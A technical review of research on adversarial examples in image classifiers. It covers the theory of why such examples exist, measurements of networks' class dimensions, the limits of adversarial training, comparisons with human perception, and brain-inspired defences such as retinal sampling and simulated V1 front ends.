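Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that every classifier has a border close to most of the images in all but one of its classes. The theorem assumes that each pixel value has a finite number of levels, as in any image file, and that the class contains at most half of all possible images. Only one class can be larger than that. For images n pixels wide and high with h colour channels, less than a fraction r of the class can withstand every change of up to

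2 + n√((h/2) ln(2/r))

pixel values. Setting r to 1% gives 92 of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image and 633 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 one. A related bound puts the L2 norm of the necessary change at no more than 3.7 and 6.3 respectively, for 8-bit images. The theorem gives no useful limit for the L∞ norm, because it lets the attacker change a value by its full range.

To see why the border is so close, suppose a very simple classifier adds up all 150,528 values and calls the image "bright" if the total is above half the maximum. For random images, the total averages 75,264 with a standard deviation of only 112, so changing a few hundred values moves most of them across the border. Dai and Gifford proved that, as images get larger, no classifier can resist such changes much better than this one.

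The proof works by counting. Two images are neighbours if they differ in one value. Any set with at most half the images grows very fast as its neighbours are repeatedly added. If many images in a class were far from its border, all the images within that distance of them would lie inside the class but outnumber it, which is impossible.

The theorem gives all possible images equal weight, and nearly all of them look like static. Photographs may be a tiny, unusual part of what a network labels "lion", so the theorem doesn't imply that a photograph of a lion is near a border.

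Dai and Gifford apply the theorem to people by imagining someone who labels pictures on a monitor and may leave a picture unlabelled. A record of past answers ensures that the same picture always gets the same label. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled pictures make up less than half of the space, and a small change can turn most of them into unlabelled ones. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings. They drew a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and it is visible in both although few pixels changed. They acknowledge that such a drawing can still be a large change in the L2 norm.

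This is much weaker than showing that people have adversarial examples in the strict sense. Someone who stops seeing a parachute once its outline is gone has not made a mistake. Also, most of the images a person would label presumably show a barely recognisable object in static, because such images far outnumber clean photographs.

### Photographs fill very little of the space

Other theorems concern the images a classifier is likely to receive. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) argues that nearly every image in a class lies close to the border, provided the class takes up enough space. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier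 does exist. They point to human vision as a reason to think natural images are concentrated in this way.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by estimating the volume of a box around each class of images. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the estimated volume was about e^(−0.80D) at 32 by 32 pixels and e^(−2.91D) at 96 by 96, where D is the number of pixel values in an image. These estimates are rough, because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals. But if the volumes are anywhere near that small, the 2018 theorem does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist.

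Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, in the sense that they needed a smaller change per pixel value. For a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The L2 norm of the whole change roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional geometry alone may not explain adversarial examples. The shape of the network's own classes may matter more.

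### Measuring a network's classes

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure those classes. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above a threshold, usually 90%. To find a member, they started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the image passed the threshold. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the manifold's dimension in two ways.

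The first measure, the participation ratio, depends on how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, it equals

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

The participation ratio is 10 when the variance is spread equally over ten directions. If one direction has 90% of the variance and nine others share the rest, the ratio is only about 1.2.

The second measure comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The measure underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so the table's figures for networks are lower bounds.

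| Network and image size | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour dimension, network | Nearest-neighbour dimension, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, 3,072 values | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 3,072 values | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 150,528 values | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
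| CLIP, 150,528 values | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues required an image to match a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a similarity of at least 0.6. A string of random letters gave about the same dimension as a real description, and all the samples looked like noise. But ordinary photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description, so this threshold would also exclude most real photographs of what the phrase describes.

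*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found very high dimensions with a different method. It searched random flat slices of image space for images that a network classified confidently. Two flat surfaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. Since slices with relatively few dimensions were enough to find each CIFAR-10 class, the paper estimated that every class had more than 3,000 dimensions.

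Dimension estimates for photographs vary with the method. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports a nearest-neighbour dimension of 26 for CIFAR-10 cats, and between 18 and 33 with four other estimators. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, which is far above the 10 that Salvatore and colleagues found but still far below 3,060.

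### Why a higher-dimensional class is closer

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. They treat a class as a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions and has no thickness in the others. If the image and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, the average squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

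where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. The first term counts this amount in full for each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. The second term covers the other dimensions and counts only the part of the distance that extends beyond the ellipsoid.

For CIFAR-10, two random images have an average squared distance of 512. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is almost as far from a random image, at about 509. Salvatore and colleagues report about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, although the formula gives about 11 for the radii they used. Both values are much smaller than 509 but still too large for an ordinary attack, because an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 distance of at most 3.0.

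In this model, a concept's distance from a random image depends on its width as well as its dimension. A ball with a radius of 1 extends in all 3,072 dimensions, but it is so narrow that its average squared distance from a random image is about 468, hardly less than the 20-dimensional ellipsoid's.

A class can have a high dimension without filling most of the space. A cube with sides 1% shorter than those of image space has the same number of dimensions but only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes, so ten classes cannot each fill most of the space. Salvatore and colleagues' claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people do is plausible, but dimension alone does not establish it.

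### The test across 18 networks

If dimension explains vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes that lie farther from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by robust accuracy. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to an average participation ratio of about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the class rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional classes to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

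People could sometimes recognise samples from the low-dimensional classes. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and no samples were recognisable.

The sampling method probably produces part of this pattern. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at the CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at the ImageNet size, close to the results for the standard networks. With those networks, the search barely changes the noise before it passes the threshold, so the samples keep the dimension of noise. The search must change the image more to pass the threshold on a robust network, which removes more of the noise and lowers the ratio. The dimension of a class and its distance from noise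 are therefore not independent tests. A search that began from plain grey images could find a different part of the same class and give a much lower dimension.

The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which usually give the correct class of a photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%. And an attack only has to cross the nearest border, not reach another class's confident region, so a network can still fail on 29% of attacked images even when those regions are far away.

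The distances are better evidence than the dimensions. If a search from almost any noise image reaches the "cat" class after a tiny change, then that class is close to almost every noise image, whatever the dimension of the class.

Lower dimension is not always associated with better vision, either. Fort and colleagues found that networks that were more robust to random noise and other ordinary distortions had higher-dimensional classes. Networks trained on random labels, which had learned nothing useful about new images, had lower-dimensional ones.

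### Which images people would accept

Salvatore and colleagues used different sets of images to compare networks with people. They searched among all possible images when testing a network, but used natural photographs for people, even though people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. A fair comparison would include every image that people confidently call a cat.

The set of images that people recognize as cats has the full 3,072 dimensions by the strict mathematical definition. People still see a cat when the pixel values of a cat photograph change slightly, in any combination. The set therefore contains a small full-dimensional region around each cat photograph.

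These invisible changes hardly affect the participation ratio because they add little variance. Suppose the pixel values of cat photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the participation ratio is 10. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 raises the ratio only to 10.02. Noise as strong as the variation between the photographs raises it to about 40.

Other pictures that people accept as cats have a much larger effect on the participation ratio. People would easily see the cat in a 224 by 224 image that is random static except for a 56 by 56 photograph of a cat in one corner. If the small photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and the same standard deviation as before, the ratio for the whole set of such images is about 8,300. The figure of 20 for photographs is therefore a poor guide to the dimension of everything that people would call a cat.

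The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension depends on how densely the samples cover the set. If each sample is a different photograph, invisible noise changes the distances between neighbours very little, and the estimate stays near 20. If the samples include thousands of slightly altered copies of each photograph, the nearest neighbours are copies of the same picture, so the estimate reflects the noise and could reach hundreds of dimensions.

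So the gap between about 10 and 3,060 dimensions arises partly because the two figures come from different kinds of sample. A real difference remains, because people do not see a cat in the noise images that a standard network confidently labels "cat". But people's categories are not always far from noise. When Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered random noise by a squared distance of at most 900, people usually picked the intended animal. The squared distance between two random images of that size is about 25,000.

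### Whether joint features would shrink a class

Requiring a concept's features to occur together should make its class smaller, since an image has to meet more conditions. Fort and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged the predictions of several networks. The average is confident only where most of the networks agree, so its class is roughly the overlap of their classes. For small groups, the number of missing dimensions grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

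Requiring features to occur together would not reduce a class to 20 dimensions. A condition removes a dimension only if it fixes something exactly. "The ears must be above the eyes" allows a range of positions, so it reduces the volume of the class but not its strict dimension. Even if ten features each fixed one direction exactly, 3,062 of the 3,072 dimensions would remain. The background could also still vary, as it can when a person recognizes the cat in the corner of an image.

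A class can be much larger than that and still be out of an attacker's reach. In the ellipsoid model, each dimension where the class has no thickness adds 1/6 to the average squared distance. Nineteen such dimensions add about 3.2, slightly more than an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, even though the class still has 3,053 dimensions. Joint features could therefore protect a classifier without making its classes as low-dimensional as natural photographs, if faking the missing features takes a much larger change, which it did not in the ten-feature example.

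## How close adversarially trained networks come to human vision

Adversarial training only requires a network to label attacked photographs correctly. The network doesn't have to check which features occur together or use the features that people use. It might classify images roughly as people do, or in some other way that works only within the perturbation budget.

### The best robust accuracies

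On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the best established robust accuracy is 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and it labels 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. It ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026 and was still first in June, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A modified version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification.

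Progress has slowed. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues' original method scores 44% on RobustBench. The best networks reached about 60% in 2019, 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Most of the recent leaders were also trained on tens or hundreds of millions of computer-generated images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues ask whether these images resemble the test images so closely that they inflate the scores.

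On ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% with a network of a billion weights and more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then trained briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 71.54% under AutoAttack. The difference means little, because Wang and colleagues tested 5,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

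Robust networks still make more mistakes than ordinary networks on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. At the budgets above, the robust networks were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This loss doesn't show that robust networks are unlike people, because if people ignore fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests, they also lose the predictive information in those features.

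Training on images and text together does not remove the vulnerability, since tiny perturbations also fooled Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' CLIP-based classifier. Models that can discuss images are harder to test this severely when their developers keep the weights private, because outsiders then have to rely on perturbations developed on other models.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether bigger networks and more training images would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the resulting losses:

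L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. The researchers also estimated how E depends on the quality of the generated images, which let them extrapolate to images as good as real ones. Even with images that good, the formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

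The scaling law helped improve networks at a practical scale. It indicated that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same amount of training computation, a network less than a third of that size, trained on more images, scored 71.6% instead of 70.7%. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips.

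An extrapolation this far could easily be wrong by several points. It also covers only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method might have a different upper limit.

### Attacked images that people get wrong

To see where the ceiling might come from, three members of the research team sorted the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then did the same with the unaltered originals. They averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. If people labeled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

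GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the same 2,629 images correctly, which would give it 85.31% on the full set under the same assumption. The attack targeted a different network, so this figure is not GPT-4's robust accuracy. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed nothing clear enough to identify. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

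On CIFAR-10 at this budget, a network that gave the same answers as these three people would score about 90% under attack. To score 100%, a network would have to call some pictures horses even though people see something else in them. The best network is therefore about 17 points behind people. Researchers often assume that people would score 100%, which would make the gap 26 points.

The 90% figure depends on which network the attacker started from, so it doesn't measure how well people resist attacks in general. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those from ordinary networks, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found with larger photographs. The three raters, all from the research team, were also a very small and unusual sample. They mislabelled more than one in ten of the unaltered originals, so some of their errors weren't caused by the attack.

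The small size of the pictures probably matters too. A CIFAR-10 photograph is only 32 pixels wide, so it has little detail that could show a faint outline to be false. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments with larger photographs, people made few errors even at twice this budget, although those perturbations came from networks without adversarial training.

Nor did anyone attack the three raters directly, so the network's 74% and the raters' 90% come from tests of unequal severity.

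### Similar sensitivity, different categories

Adversarially trained networks already match the brain if we compare how strongly individual units and neurons respond to small changes. In Guo and colleagues' recordings from a monkey, sites in the inferior temporal cortex were even slightly more sensitive than the networks' units.

But two equally sensitive systems can respond to different changes in an image, or sort similar responses into different categories. Guo and colleagues' comparison therefore cannot show whether a network and a person would give an unfamiliar image the same label.

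Ordinary photographs are a poor test of how closely a network matches human vision, because good networks and people agree about most of them. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced a more severe test using controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks confidently label differently. At most one of the two networks can agree with people about such an image. Experimenters search for these images instead of relying on a random sample, so they can find even rare disagreements between a network and people.

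The 2020 study used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes. According to Reznik and colleagues' summary, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network when the other network had no such training. This is evidence that adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to people's. When both networks were robust, however, people could not recognise anything in many of the images. Such images reveal a difference between people and networks, but they provide little evidence about where each would place the boundary between lions and dogs.

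### Four robust classifiers against 60 people

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures from an image generator trained on photographs. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of categories, a program adjusted the generator's inputs until one classifier favoured, say, "lion" and the other "race car". The program, which did not need gradients, tried 22 pictures at a time and focused the next round on the most successful ones.

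The researchers kept the three most divisive pictures for each combination, 1,008 in all, and ten of the 60 participants judged each one. The table compares the classifiers' robust accuracy, at a budget of 4/255, with how often they predicted an individual's choice on the pictures made to target them.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
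| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The majority choice of the other nine people who saw the same picture predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

Each picture set two of the four classifiers against each other, so their average score had to be about 50%. Their individual scores could have differed widely, but none of them stood out. If one classifier had drawn its categories as people do, it would have won most of its comparisons, and the others would have scored well below 50%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with a realistic amount of inconsistency. That classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With real people, the most robust classifier did no better than the least robust, despite a 20-point advantage in robust accuracy.

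Unclear pictures cannot explain why the classifiers disagreed with people so often. Even when all ten people chose the same label, the classifiers chose it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When individuals said they were certain, the classifiers matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while other people's majority choice matched more than 92%. A further analysis that gave more weight to confident answers, from both people and classifiers, found a weak correspondence with people for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, but no reliable one for the other two classifiers.

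### Networks that were not the target

The search deliberately exploited the four classifiers' peculiarities, but no similar search targeted people. If an experimenter could search for images that two particular people would classify differently, each of them might look just as unreliable. It is therefore fairer to compare people with classifiers that weren't used to make the images.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time on pictures made with the other three. The 17 other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues took from the RobustBench ranking, averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Much of the failure in the first test was therefore specific to the targeted classifier, but networks that weren't targeted still fell 14 points short of human agreement.

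The true gap may be somewhat smaller. The 17 networks learned from similar photographs by similar methods, so they may share some of the mistakes that the search exploited, which would bring their scores closer to 50%.

The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Adversarial training evidently leaves much undecided about how a network will label unfamiliar images. It directly constrains the network only on images close to the training photographs. For a 224 by 224 image, an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of at most 6.1, a small fraction of the typical distance between two photographs. The generated pictures could be much farther than that from any training photograph.

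The more robust of the 17 networks didn't agree better with people either. Correlations between agreement and a network's size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was reliable. With so few networks, all of them robust, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The result also doesn't contradict the 2020 finding, which came from comparing robust networks with ordinary ones.

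### Whether more human-like networks are harder to fool

Human-like vision might make a network more robust, even if the reverse isn't true. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 118 networks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They took each network's scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a library that compares models with recordings from the primate visual cortex and with human behaviour. Some of its tests measure how well models handle distorted or unusual images. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack at L∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. These budgets are far below the usual 4/255, which would have left many networks with accuracy too close to zero to compare.

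Networks' average similarity to the brain explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Their average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest perturbation budget and had no reliable relationship with robust accuracy at the two larger ones. Many of the individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the larger budgets. Average scores on distorted and unusual images explained the most, up to 27%, but those tests measure performance rather than similarity to people.

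A few tests predicted robust accuracy much better. Some compared a network with the responses of early visual areas to natural textures. Others used pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Hoak and colleagues describe these as measuring a preference for texture, but a high score means the network chose the shape.

This correlation may not mean that people resist attacks because they recognise objects by shape. Doshi and colleagues found that shape bias rises when a network receives stronger adversarial training, so any adversarially trained networks among the 118 would help produce the correlation even if recognising objects by shape did nothing for robustness. With 106 tests and three budgets, a few high correlations could also arise by chance.

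Training networks to use the features that people use gives more direct evidence. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Alignment* with a method called the neural harmonizer. In nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures, people had marked the parts of the object that mattered for recognising it, and they tended to choose animals' faces and the wheels of cars. During training, the harmonizer adds a penalty to the loss when the pixels that most affect the network's answer lie outside the marked parts.

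A harmonized ResNet-50 was 14 points more accurate than an adversarially trained one, but a perturbation about 60% as large was enough to fool it. Successful attacks on harmonized networks concentrated on the parts of the image that people had marked. For example, an attack would distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the picture alone. Linsley and colleagues argue that such attacks are less of a threat because people are more likely to notice them or to have trouble recognising the object too.

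The main weakness of this study is its attack, a PGD search of only three steps, which may overstate robustness. The risk is greater here because the harmonizer reshapes the gradient that PGD follows. In the same test, the most accurate of 283 networks, which had no adversarial training, withstood perturbations about as large as adversarially trained networks did. This is hard to believe because ordinary networks do so badly under stronger attacks. The researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger attack and saw a similar pattern, but only on a very small scale.

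Their results for networks trained without the harmonizer also count against a simple link between robustness and reliance on human features. More accurate networks withstood larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70), but successful attacks on them corresponded less closely to the parts of the image that people use (−0.53). If the short attack can be trusted, the more accurate networks were harder to fool even though they relied less on human features.

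The best-supported causal claim is that adversarial training makes networks resemble people in some ways. When researchers varied the training but kept the network's design fixed, both its shape bias and its ability to produce perturbations that work on people changed. Adversarially trained networks are still far from sharing people's categories, and making already robust networks more robust has not brought them any closer to people. Resembling people in particular features may also make networks more robust, but the evidence is limited to correlations with several possible causes and one training method that has been tested mostly against weak attacks.

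## Giving classifiers properties of human vision

If some property of human vision protects people from adversarial images, a network with the same property might be harder to fool. Researchers have tried this with the eye's uneven sampling, the filters of the visual cortex, the gradual development of infants' sight and recordings from the brain. Others have designed classifiers that accept a label only when several kinds of evidence agree. Even if a property makes a network harder to fool, people may not rely on it, since they may have other protections that networks lack.

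### Why a defence needs an attack of its own

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can score well by moving the borders between classes away from ordinary photographs, which is real robustness. It can also score well by leaving the borders in place and making the gradient useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking.

Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. The adversarial images still exist, and an attacker can find many of them by using the gradient of the same network without the rounding. Random noise inside a network can also mask the gradient by changing its direction on every run, but averaging over many runs recovers much of the gradient.

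For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for adaptive attacks, which testers design after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. The paper also recommends scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it. If one attack fools a network on half the test images and another fools it on the other half, the network's accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but zero against someone who tries both.

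Defences have a poor record under such tests. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting attacked images, and seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference turned out to rely on masked gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences that researchers had already tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) nevertheless automated part of it, with a tool that searches through combinations of known techniques. On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

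### Uneven sampling in the eye

The human eye records fine detail only near the centre of gaze. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) describes two networks that imitate this. The first resamples each image densely around a fixation point and more sparsely farther away, then averages its scores over five fixation points. The second imitates the range of scales at which the cortex analyses each part of a scene. It takes crops 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide around each fixation point, shrinks the larger three to 40 pixels, and processes each crop in a separate branch.

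At budgets up to 0.02, or about 5/255, the gains over the best ordinary network ranged from zero to about 30 percentage points. Neither design helped much at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, both were less robust than an adversarially trained network. The retinal version labelled unaltered ImageNet photographs slightly more accurately than an ordinary network (62.9% against 59.5%), while the version with several scales was less accurate (56.3%).

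Shrinking and re-enlarging the whole image evenly made a network less robust, so losing detail does not explain the retinal network's gain. Vuyyuru and colleagues suspect that uneven sampling leads the network to use larger features. When they checked for gradient masking, attacks with many steps did at least as much damage as attacks with one, and running up to 1,000 steps changed little.

They suggest that these two mechanisms partly explain why people resist small perturbations, and that a separate anomaly detector may deal with large ones. Their reason is that people seem to start noticing perturbations at about the size where the mechanisms stop helping. But such a detector would not explain how people still see the right object.

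The retina probably plays a limited role in human resistance to adversarial examples, since Veerabadran and colleagues detected no strong benefit from designing perturbations to pass through a simulated retina.

### Filters and noise from the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in monkeys' V1. The better a network predicted the neurons' responses, the better it withstood very small attacks (a correlation of 0.85).

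They then replaced the first layers of several networks with a simulated V1. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and angles and stay fixed during training. Some units respond only when the light and dark bars fall in the right places, as "simple" cells do, and others respond wherever the bars fall, as "complex" cells do. Each unit also adds random noise that grows with its response, because a real neuron's response to the same input varies slightly each time.

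With this front end, ResNet-50's average accuracy under white-box attack rose from 16.4% to 51.1%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. An adversarially trained network did about as well under attack (52.3%) but much worse on clean images (62.4%). However, the largest L∞ budget in these tests was 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its reviewers also had concerns about how strongly the paper had tested robustness.

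Removing the noise reduced the gain by 30.6 points, nearly all of it. But adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half the improvement, so the noise alone doesn't explain the gain. More than half of the gain also remained when the researchers switched the noise off after training, so the later layers had become more robust during training.

The details of the biology mattered less. Accuracy under attack did not fall when Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' properties evenly from the biological range rather than from the distributions measured in primates. The front end also predicted V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, even though robustness differed greatly. The network's protection therefore does not come from matching V1 more closely, at least by this measure.

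Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea with a small network on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. They also replaced the simulated V1 with wavelets, which are mathematical filters at several scales that use no recordings from animals.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 with neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
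| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with weak uniform noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets with stronger uniform noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary first layer | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The simulated V1 ranks above adversarial training under AutoAttack but below it under PGD, where its accuracy is about the level of guessing. That is still better than an ordinary network of this kind, which gets nothing right at this budget. AutoAttack is usually the harder test, but it lowered the accuracy of the networks that contained noise much less than PGD did.

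Real neurons are noisy, and noise helps these networks, so it could help people too. But wavelets with plain noise did better than the imitation of V1, so the benefit is not specific to the cortex. Randomised smoothing uses noise to provide a mathematical guarantee. A program classifies many noisy copies of an image and chooses the most common label, and a theorem gives the size of perturbation within which that label very probably cannot change. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that this size is typically smaller than that of the perturbations people fail to see.

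### Feedback over time

Most of these networks pass signals forward once, whereas the visual cortex also has connections within each area and from later areas back to earlier ones. Mumuni and Mumuni report promising results from adding such connections to networks. They also list predictive coding among the brain-inspired approaches to robustness. In its usual form, later layers predict the activity of earlier ones, and the system adjusts until the predictions fit. If the later layers answered "crocodile", their predictions would conflict with the banana features in the early layers, and the network could revise its answer.

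In the V1 study, Dapello and colleagues also attacked CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the brain, which send signals through the same units several times. Without the simulated V1, their stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of CORnet-S, ResNet-50 and AlexNet nearly to chance. Recurrence of this kind is evidently not enough to resist such attacks. But CORnet-S repeats its processing within each simulated area and sends nothing back from areas that represent objects to those that detect edges, so the result doesn't count against feedback in general.

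Feedback also makes robustness harder to test. The gradient has to pass back through every repetition and may fade or become unreliable. A feedback network could then seem robust because the attack searched poorly, so testers should attack the whole process and check that running the attack for longer does not change the result.

### Training that follows infants' sight

Newborns see a blurred world with weak contrast and little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of how visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop up to the age of 25 and used them to adjust a network's training images. In the main version, each pass through the training set represented two months of life. Early images were blurred and nearly grey, with their weakest spatial-frequency components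 removed to imitate poor contrast sensitivity. All tests used ordinary sharp images.

At the strongest setting tested, accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%, and under FGSM from 17% to 40%. The networks also relied much more on shape when it conflicted with texture. Those trained with the three versions of the new method had shape biases of 0.70 to 0.90, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 0.96 for adults. Shape bias can rise without better shape recognition, but these networks also improved on a harder test, which hides abstract shapes in the layout of a scene. The most shape-biased network found the shape in 36% of those pictures, compared with 9% for the ordinary network.

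The development of contrast sensitivity contributed most to shape bias and robustness. Training with it alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for training with only the development of sharpness. This is probably because strong low-frequency components carry an object's overall form, while weak ones carry mostly texture. Networks that received the same mixture of images in a shuffled order had a lower shape bias.

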